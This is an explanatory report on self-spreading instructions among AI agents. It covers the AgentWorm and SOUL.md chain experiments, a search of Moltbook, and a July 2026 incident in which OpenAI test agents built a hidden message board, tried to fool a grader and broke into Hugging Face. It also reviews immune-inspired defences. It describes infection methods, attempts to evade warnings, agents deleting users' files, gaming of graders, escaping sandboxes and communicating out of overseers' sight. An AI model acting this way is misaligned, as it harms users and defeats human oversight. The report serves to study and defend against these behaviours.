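- **Anything shared with other agents.** In Hermes Agent, the other framework tested with AgentWorm, SOUL.md belongs to the whole machine. One infected agent can therefore affect every session on it.
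- **Passwords and access keys.** One AgentWorm payload collects system settings, which can include keys. Cleaning the agent does not make stolen keys safe, so the operator has to replace them.

Rebuilding the agent's whole environment from a clean copy deals with many of these items at once, but the agent loses any useful notes it made after that copy was taken.

Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents are infected, resetting them one at a time may fail because the rest can reinfect them. The operator would have to reset most of them together, or keep the clean ones isolated until the others are clean too.

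The chain experiment suggests that operators could test a cleaned agent before readmission by starting a new session, connecting the agent only to a decoy, and checking whether it tries to pass anything on. Agents with the instructions in ordinary files failed to pass them on in 68% of cases, so a single test would miss about two thirds of these infections. If the tests were independent, four would still miss 21%, and eight would miss about 5%. An infection that waits for a particular cue could go undetected in all of them.

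### Models, tasks and harmful content

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even the first agent refused the instructions in its own SOUL.md, deleted them and warned the other agent. Refining the instructions specifically against Sonnet also failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty.

GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had resisted the AI-dominance ideology in the coding experiment. An agent that rejects an openly harmful ideology may still accept a harmful action, so an operator should test for both.

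Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. In the chain, Haiku did not pass on any of the harmful ideologies. Repeated attempts to make it leak secrets and spread the instruction to do so also failed, although they had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

But Haiku did spread the instruction to delete a user's files. In one session, an agent deleted credentials, a personal budget and research notes, then saved the instructions for the next session. It did this even though OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md includes an instruction to treat the user's data with respect.

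Agents with work to do spread the infection less than idle ones, mainly because infected agents were often distracted by their project files and did not pass the instructions on. But they still had the instructions and might have acted on them in a quieter session, so a drop in new infections during a busy week does not mean that agents have recovered.

Giving agents a well-defined personality did not reliably protect them. An agent playing a pirate accepted the instructions and confirmed each step in character.

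### How the messages changed as they spread

The ideologies from the coding experiment did poorly in the chain. Two of them, AI dominance and German dominance, failed to infect even the first target. Concern for whales lasted only a few hops. The other three lasted ten, but agents questioned about these ideologies showed only weak signs of them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then refined new versions in the chain itself. Some kept their ideology mostly intact over ten hops, while others gradually lost it but kept spreading just as well. In one chain about American dominance, later agents passed on the idea that they depended on the Linux computers they ran on. In another, the demand for AI rights disappeared, but a moral practice survived in which each agent treats the next one as a real mind and asks it to do the same.

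The content changed partly because agents retold it in their own words and partly because it mixed with the standard text in SOUL.md. Instructions to copy the message exactly reduced these changes.

Drift can make an infection less harmful but harder to trace, because a detector that looks for the original ideology could miss agents that are still spreading the altered version. A filter can recognise exact copies more easily, but they stay harmful.

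AgentWorm had a similar trade-off. When agents passed the worm on in messages they wrote themselves, each hop succeeded 74% of the time and the average chain lasted 3.0 of a possible five hops. When they recommended an infected skill package, each hop succeeded 96% of the time and the average chain lasted 4.8. The package stays the same from one agent to the next, but removing it from the marketplace would block that route for every agent.

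An infection can also become more contagious. In chains of 20 hops, Papadopoulos and colleagues erased every file except SOUL.md between sessions to follow changes in a single text. They then tested each surviving version 50 times. Some versions of the cryptocurrency and installation instructions infected more agents than the originals. The best of several versions would probably look somewhat better than the original by chance alone, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

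### One paragraph of warning

The most effective defence in the chain was a short paragraph added to SOUL.md, warning that some other agents were carrying self-spreading patterns of thought. It included instructions to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on, and to help stop the spread. With this warning in place, the action viruses stopped spreading.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to get around the warning. Over 15 generations, a language model wrote more than 150 new versions of the instructions, using full transcripts of the failed attempts to improve them. None spread beyond one hop among warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. The best version of the cryptocurrency instructions infected the next agent about 5% of the time. By the 1/p rule, each infected agent would need to contact about 20 others to sustain the spread, even if that rate held at later hops.

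In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. The warning stopped the spread but did not protect that agent's user, and even one such failure is serious if the action is deleting files.

Many warned agents also cured the agent that tried to infect them, by persuading it to remove the instructions from its SOUL.md. As with Cowpox, cutting off all contact would have prevented these cures. One cured agent left itself a note to assume that its files could be compromised and to consult other agents when unsure. The first part is good advice, but consulting other agents could also reinfect it.

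Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. The researchers tested three levels of warning on four models. The first asked for general caution, the second added an instruction to treat outside content as data, and the third added an instruction that agents never change their own files because of that content. The table shows the attack success rate.

| How the worm arrived | No warning | General caution | Outside content is data | Protect own files |
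|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill package | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| Overall | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Several differences could explain the gap between the studies. The warning in the chain described self-spreading requests directly, while the AgentWorm warnings covered untrusted content and changes to files. AgentWorm could try each target up to three times. A skill package reaches the agent as something to install rather than as a request from a stranger. The studies also used different models.

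In the AgentWorm transcripts, once the harmful instructions were in the same file as the warning, agents gave both equal authority and tended to follow whichever was more specific. A warning is therefore most useful before an infection, and after one, an operator should restore the file before relying on the warning. Testing the chain's warning against AgentWorm on the same models would show how much its wording matters.

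A warning about requests to spread would probably also fail to stop a bias that spreads without any such request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used seemingly unrelated text in one agent's prompt to bias it towards a particular concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening on the way but not disappearing. Because it fades with distance, such a bias is a smaller threat than instructions that agents copy word for word.

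### On a social network, simulated and real

Agents on a social network can reach many others with one post, so they may easily make the number of contacts needed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of users at its peak. To study it safely, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation called Clawstagram and had six agents fill it with posts.

An uninfected agent visited the site while the newest post contained harmful instructions. If the agent saved them, the experimenters wiped its conversation, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let the agent visit again. The chain continued only if the agent wrote a post that infected another agent.

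No version of the mind virus spread from agent to agent through posts among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, even with an empty SOUL.md and a harmless message. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and the other posts distracted them. The infected agents mixed the instructions with the site's usual topics, and their own posts were too vague to infect anyone.

A hybrid attack did better. The post persuaded an agent to run an installation script that overwrote its SOUL.md, so the agent did not have to copy anything correctly. The attack crossed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but did not work on Haiku. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test it over further hops. Even a 5% rate could be enough to keep the attack spreading if each infected agent's post reached more than 20 others under the same conditions, but on a busy site few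 agents would see the post while it was still the newest.

The imitation may have been harder to infect than the real site in one respect, because agents often recognised the same few names on their second visit and may have seen little point in posting again.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched a collection of real Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. Removing a large spam campaign left about 700,000 posts. They used keywords to find some 35,000 that might have been written to spread themselves, and a language model narrowed these to about 2,000 posts by around 400 accounts. The researchers then looked for posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

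One or a few accounts wrote most of the posts in each of several groups that at first looked like outbreaks. The most prominent group invited agents to post in a particular forum and copy the invitation into their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at nearly identical intervals produced most of the activity. Some other agents followed the invitation, but the forum went quiet soon after the seven stopped, which suggests that those agents did not spread the invitation to others.

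A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. Its posts included an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, and other agents kept posting about it for a short time after its main promoter began posting less. But other agents made fewer than ten posts containing the command, and some of the interest may have come from people who had read about the religion elsewhere.

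The search is good evidence that no openly self-spreading message had taken over Moltbook by March 2026. It is weaker evidence against quieter infections, because the keyword filter would probably have missed a bias like the one in *Thought Virus*, and the collected data did not include the agents' own files, where instructions could remain without producing any posts.

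## Isolated agents that made contact: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, four months after the period covered by the Moltbook search, harmful behaviour did spread among real agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

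Two detailed accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The other account is OpenAI's technical report, which also covers the events before and after the attack.

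### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A service that supplied software to the sandboxes became an unintended channel between them.

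This had happened before. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note on the service asking for a file it needed, and other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also missed or failed to act on other warnings.

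The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next afternoon, agents were writing to each other again. Late that evening, an agent with an impossible task, which didn't know about the first board, started a second one to ask for help. The second board soon became the main one, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

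The agents quickly found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject such answers, so many began looking for ways to fool the grader. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent posted Hugging Face login credentials that it had found exposed online, and on 11 July agents broke into the company's systems. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

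OpenAI was not using a grader of this kind, so the attack could not have helped the agents cheat. They still downloaded four private code repositories and reached internal data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

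### What the investigators could read

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for their authors. They found the exact action that had produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more.

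Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but could not rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the original agents had falsified as tests. The number of attackers is an estimate because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications.

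OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators were not asked to assess how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The investigation also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed some technical figures and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

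The evidence on how the behaviour spread is unusually detailed because it includes the messages and reasoning of most participants. The evidence on detection and containment comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### What newcomers took from the board

An agent that found the board could pick up tools, credentials, research notes and assignments. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

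Agents also copied each other's habits. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and this time the practice spread. At least one agent that saw a mailbox explicitly decided to copy it.

The attack on Hugging Face spread much faster. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. That figure covers only 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and the great majority never used the board.

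Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. They allowed several reasons per agent and did not check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| To gain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
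| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour, so most agents did not join simply because another agent told them to. Their goal was already to get past the grader, and the board gave them a new way to try.

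Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled this as the main motive for only about 30% of the 100 agents, and learning about the grader as the main motive for about 60%. Most of the agents mentioned both.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

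A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, while others posted their concerns on the message board instead. An obvious way to report problems might have helped a little, but operators cannot count on agents to report them.

### Was it an infection?

Most participants in the attack on Hugging Face joined after reading about it on the board, so they fit the definition of infected agents fairly well. The cheating fits less well, because many agents were already looking for a way to cheat and found the board through that search.

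The agents also had enough in common that they could have behaved alike without influencing each other. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had ExploitGym tasks.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important common cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

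Training was probably another common cause. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the main model extended this habit to improvised channels. Training then rewarded the behaviour in some cases. The model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so erasing the messages on 6 July could not remove what it had already learned.

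An epidemic model that counts contacts between pairs of agents would describe the board poorly, because one post could reach every agent that looked at it. The number of participants also depended on when OpenAI launched more agents. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted, but only 23 more joined them in the next three. Many later participants came from batches launched on 10 and 11 July.

The July incident was more like the accidental outbreaks that Wu and colleagues at Tencent describe, which start when one agent goes wrong by itself, than like an attack by an outsider. In July, however, several agents went wrong in similar ways at about the same time. Removing the agent that started the main board might have delayed the outbreak, but other agents had already started another board five hours earlier.

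An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same tasks with and without access to other agents' messages, but neither account describes one. Until somebody runs such a test, "infection" is a reasonable term for how the agents took up the attack, but not for the whole incident.

### Detection and containment

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

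Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity there. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. By then, the agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

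The alert on 19 July came 22 days after OpenAI staff first linked an earlier alert to agents using the service as a message board, 11 days after the main board appeared, and eight days after the attack began. A quarantine would have had to start much sooner, because participation in the attack passed 90% within hours.

According to OpenAI, responders first disabled 311 parts of the service that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also blocked outgoing network access from the sandboxes and later removed the whole service from that research environment.

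OpenAI then quarantined the main model rather than individual agents, which makes sense if any agent running that model might start another board. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

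### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes share. It is also expanding its use of monitors that read agents' private reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff correctly linked the alert to the agents' message board but let the run continue.

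*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This might help with agents that follow assignments from the message board, but less with those that find a useful tool there and decide to use it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software from its public products. Both results come from OpenAI, which chose the tests after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a hundredfold reduction might not prevent an outbreak in a test with tens of thousands of agents, because one agent can post an attack method for all the others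 to read.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 cases to the public. These cases were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

The lawsuit also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had started strengthening its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting escapes but still took too long to stop the run.

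### Messages that outlast their authors

An unplanned event during the attack suggests what can happen when agents disappear but their messages stay. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and investigators could not determine why. By early that day, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the credentials and tools on the board, and agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code the next day.

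OpenAI's systems sometimes reset an agent's sandbox and returned its memory to an earlier state, but this did not remove the agent's messages from the board either. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Some agents saved notes there to keep them through a reset. The board therefore worked much like the persistent files in the mind virus experiments, except that any agent that found the board could read the notes.

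Later agents could use this material without direct contact with the agents that wrote it. According to Wijk and colleagues, a new group found the board after 13 July and adopted earlier agents' method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that agents in the earlier attack had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator control.

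Separate sandboxes and a ban on direct messages are therefore not enough to isolate agents. Operators also have to check every service the sandboxes share, including those that seem unrelated to communication. They could repeat Wu and colleagues' simple test on each service by trying to send data from one run to another. This incident cannot show how often agents elsewhere would make contact, because it involved an unusually persistent model, impossible tasks and reduced safeguards.

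When operators quarantine an agent, they also need to lock whatever it has written to shared services, keep a copy for investigators, and stop other agents from reading it. Cleaning the service once may not be enough. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, but agents could still leave messages on the rebuilt service, and they created two more boards within three days.

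## Designs modelled on the immune system: self-recognition, vaccines and shared memory

OpenAI's staff had to stop the agents of July 2026 from outside, whereas the body fights infection without anyone directing it. Immune cells throughout the body recognise invaders, respond locally and remember them afterwards. Computer scientists have tried to copy this since the 1990s, and recent designs apply the idea to AI agents.

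### Telling self from non-self

The body makes T cells, a type of immune cell, with random receptors. An organ called the thymus destroys most of the cells that react to the body's own proteins, so the survivors react mainly to foreign material. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) adapted this process to detect modified files. Their method, negative selection, generates random patterns called detectors and discards any that match normal data. If a remaining detector later matches something, the data has changed.

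*Negative Selection Algorithms*, an introduction to the method, uses strings of five zeros and ones as an example. The detector `1***1` matches any string that starts and ends with 1. Suppose the normal strings are 00110, 01100 and 10010, and the program generates four detectors:

| Detector | Normal strings it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `1***1` | None | Keep |
| `11***` | None | Keep |
| `0*1**` | 00110 and 01100 | Discard |
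| `**01*` | 10010 | Discard |

A virus that changes 10010 to 10011 sets off the first detector, but one that changes 01100 to 01101 goes undetected because the two remaining detectors cover only 12 of the 29 abnormal strings.

Unlike an ordinary virus scanner, negative selection needs no sample of the virus, but it requires much more computation when normal data is varied. If a random detector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching any given normal string, it has a 37% chance of matching none of 1,000 normal strings, but only about one chance in 22,000 of matching none of 10,000. Because the program discards any detector that matches a normal string, it would discard almost every detector it made in the second case. Researchers who later applied negative selection to network traffic had trouble scaling it, and an agent's normal messages are probably more varied than network traffic.

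Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. At about the same time, Jeffrey Kephart of IBM, who had helped work out the epidemic threshold for computer viruses, designed an immune system that also handled the steps after detection. When a computer behaved oddly and a scan found no known virus, the system ran decoy programs for the virus to infect. Nothing else should alter a decoy, so an altered decoy provided a sample of the virus. Software then picked out a stretch of the virus's code that was unlikely to occur in legitimate programs and gave it to the scanner as a signature. In a later version, computers sent samples to a central laboratory, which analysed them automatically and sent back a cure.

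Kephart also wanted infected computers to warn their neighbours by sending them the virus's signature. A neighbour that found the same virus would pass the warning on, while an uninfected one would keep the signature but send nothing. The warning would therefore follow the infection and die out with it. This scheme relied on recognisable code, which is absent when agents persuade each other in their own words.

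### Looking for damage

The body tolerates a lot of foreign material, including food and gut bacteria. To explain this, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994 that the immune system responds mainly to alarm signals from damaged or stressed cells, and that foreignness alone is not enough to start an attack. In the early 2000s, Uwe Aickelin and colleagues suggested using this principle, known as danger theory, to detect intruders in computer networks.

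For agents, signs of damage might include deleted files, a crashed service or a sudden rise in failed logins. A monitor that acted only on such signs would not flag an agent merely for doing something new, which should reduce false positives. The crash of OpenAI's software service on 4 July was one such sign.

The drawback is that damage appears only after the harmful act, and some of it leaves no trace, as when an agent copies customer records to an outsider. Danger theory is therefore more useful for deciding whether to quarantine an unfamiliar agent than for catching the first harmful act.

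### Vaccines in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested a vaccine for AI agents. Before an agent starts work, operators add to its history a false memory of having dealt safely with a harmful message.

Seven agents worked in a simulated chemical laboratory to improve the crystals of a porous material. Atlas managed the project, Bohr reviewed literature, Curie did modelling, Deng operated the laboratory robot, Edison designed equipment, Faraday advised on chemistry and safety, and Gauss analysed data. Each agent could message the others and run code.

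After the agents had processed two messages, the experimenters sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion in the laboratory. They chose the target at random but excluded Atlas, who had authority over the others, and Deng, who would probably have carried out the instruction without spreading it. The instruction therefore had to pass between agents, who mostly reworded it, until one ran the dangerous code.

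Peigné and colleagues compared two types of vaccine:

- A passive vaccine shows the agent refusing. In one, somebody asks the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains, and the agent ignores the message as spam.
- An active vaccine shows the agent refusing and warning a colleague. In one, Atlas asks the agent to send the microscopes to an outside address. The agent suspects that an attacker has hijacked Atlas, and tells Edison that it has received a harmful message.

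The warning to Edison sensibly does not repeat the harmful request, because quoting it could spread the attack. None of the vaccines mentioned explosions, so the test measured whether the agents could apply the example to a different threat.

For comparison, the experimenters gave other groups a safety instruction in the system prompt. The passive version was to watch for attempts to get around the agents' rules, and the active version was to alert the other agents as well.

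The first experiment tested each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, using each of 12 attack texts three times. Robustness is the share of runs without an explosion. The second experiment gave agents harmless but unusual requests and measured how many they accepted.

| Defence | Robustness | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
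| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With 180 runs per defence, these rates correspond to 42 explosions without a defence, 30 with passive vaccines and 18 with active ones. Chance could explain the fall from 42 to 30 but is unlikely to explain the fall to 18. There were 22 explosions with active instructions, which is too close to 18 to tell which active defence was safer.

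### Which defences reduced cooperation

Peigné and colleagues conclude that their defences tend to reduce cooperation. On average, the instructions did reduce it, but the vaccines did not. This pattern is less consistent across individual models. Each cell in the table below gives robustness, then the share of harmless requests accepted, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
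|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |

The trade-off was clearest with the August version of GPT-4o. Active instructions prevented every explosion but reduced the number of harmless requests the agents accepted from 165 of 180 to 30. A passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, and the agents still accepted 165. On GPT-4 Turbo, instructions were slightly safer than vaccines but made agents refuse far more harmless requests.

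Neither vaccine worked on every model. The passive one had no effect on GPT-4o mini, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had seven explosions with the active vaccine and five without it. More than half of the active vaccine's overall improvement came from GPT-4o mini, where explosions fell from 18 to 5.

The difference in cooperation may arise because an instruction to be vigilant applies to every message, while an example shows what a harmful request looks like. The experiments did not test this explanation, but their results give operators a reason to check whether the warning paragraph from the mind virus experiments also makes agents refuse harmless requests.

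Accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation. A vaccinated agent might accept such requests and still slow the group down with needless warnings, and Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring the work of the whole system instead. In the second experiment, they also vaccinated the agents partway through a conversation, assuming this would have the same effect as vaccinating them at the start.

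Robustness is also a limited measure of containment, because a run counted as safe if the agents stopped sending messages or reached the message limit, even if several were infected. The defences did reduce the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 with passive instructions on GPT-4 Turbo. But the published rates do not give a reproduction number, so they cannot show whether an infection would die out in a larger group.

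The models in the study are now old, and the attacks were simple. None was designed to get past a vaccinated agent. A vaccine also works the same way as memory poisoning, by inserting a false memory. An attacker who could write to an agent's history might plant a memory in which the agent obeyed a strange request and everything went well.

### Remembering real attacks

Natural immunity also improves with exposure. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a guard that stores records of attacks it has encountered. It protects single models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

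The guard stores a model's internal activations for earlier attacks and harmless prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the guard finds the most similar records of each type, averages each set, and classifies the prompt by which average is closer. One agent then drafts a reply, and another checks whether the reply and the classification make sense. The guard adds the result to its memory.

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, but its introduction gives an average of 85%. Neither figure covers infections that pass between agents. This kind of memory could help with reworded attacks because it compares internal activations instead of exact wording. But if the checking agent approves a harmful prompt, the guard stores it as harmless and becomes more likely to accept similar prompts.

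### Two complete immune systems

Two designs try to combine these functions. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose six layers of defence, some inside the agent's reasoning process. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, draws on cell biology more widely and provides working software called Operon.

| Immune function | Shen and colleagues | Banu |
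|---|---|---|
| Barriers such as skin | Sandboxes, gateways and cleaning of inputs | Limits on what each group of agents can do |
| Innate immunity, which is fast and general | Fixed rules, known attack signatures and records of normal behaviour | Filters for known attack phrases and checks on message format |
| Adaptive immunity, which targets particular threats | New vaccines made in response to an attack | Labels showing where each message came from, checked before risky actions |
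| Immune memory | Vaccines shared between agents | A store of known attacks |
| Isolation of infected tissue | Quarantine as one of four responses a vaccine can trigger | Temporary loss of abilities or a limit on activity |

The other two layers in Shen and colleagues' design are a hardware identity for each agent and an audit of the messages between agents.

Quarantine plays a small part in both designs. A vaccine that recognises a harmful input or state can allow it, block it, quarantine it or raise an alert. The definition does not specify how long the quarantine lasts or what ends it. Banu's nearest equivalent keeps the agent running with fewer abilities, which is similar to holding its messages while somebody investigates.

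### How Shen and colleagues' vaccines would work

A vaccine in this design can be text, such as a rule or an example, or a change to the model itself. The laboratory's false memories would count as text. Shen and colleagues consider text vaccines easy to inspect and undo, but they also think clever attacks can get past them and that they can be lost when a conversation grows too long.

One way to change the model is to add a steering vector. Engineers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts and calculate a vector that points from one group towards the other. While the model runs, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations to steer the model away from harmful reasoning. Another method adds a small set of weights, which operators can load or remove without restarting the model. Shen and colleagues expect these vaccines to resist attacks in text better,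 but warn that they may fit known attacks too closely.

The system would make new vaccines in a loop. One component monitors the agent for signs of attack and proposes vaccines. A second, named after the thymus, tests each vaccine on a collection of harmless behaviour, and a third installs those that pass. This test resembles the step in which Forrest and colleagues discard detectors that match normal data.

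The test measures the Autoimmunity Rate, the share of harmless actions that a vaccine blocks. Shen and colleagues suggest a limit of 1% to 5%. The agent's reasoning must also stay about as consistent with its goal as it was before the vaccine.

Agents would then share successful vaccines. Each vaccine message would contain a signature of the attack, an expiry time and proof of which agent it came from. The signature is a hash, a short code calculated from the attack pattern. With an ordinary hash, changing a single word produces a different code, so the signature would not match a reworded attack unless something else had already recognised the underlying pattern.

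Shen and colleagues also describe vaccination with an epidemic model. Two of its equations cover susceptible agents (S) and vaccinated agents (V):

dS/dt = −βSI + γR − δVS

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

I and R are the infected and recovered agents. The term βSI gives new infections, γR gives recovered agents that lose their immunity, and δVS gives susceptible agents that gain protection from vaccinated ones. The term ηH adds newly vaccinated agents, and ωV removes those whose vaccine has expired.

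The equations do not keep the total number of agents constant. If 100 agents have the vaccine and ω is 0.1, ten lose their protection each round and drop out of the model instead of returning to the susceptible group. The model therefore understates how many agents an infection could reach after vaccines expire. Adding ωV to the first equation would return these agents to the susceptible group, and subtracting ηH would remove agents from that group as they are vaccinated.

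All of this is still a plan. Shen and colleagues say they have not run large-scale experiments on the Autoimmunity Rate, response speed or how quickly attacks would evade a vaccine. They also warn that constant monitoring might make agents too slow for urgent work.

### What Banu has built and measured

In Banu's design, the software labels each message according to the channel it came through. A user's message that looks exactly like a tool's output still has the user's label. If an action requires a more trusted label, the message fails the check however it is worded. This resembles CaMeL's tracking of where data came from.

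Banu proves this property but notes that an untrusted message can still confuse an agent, and that the proof does not cover an attacker who takes over a trusted channel. The second limit is serious because the default setting trusts tools more than users, and tools regularly bring in text that outsiders wrote. Banu also lists poisoned tools as a way to evade the labels.

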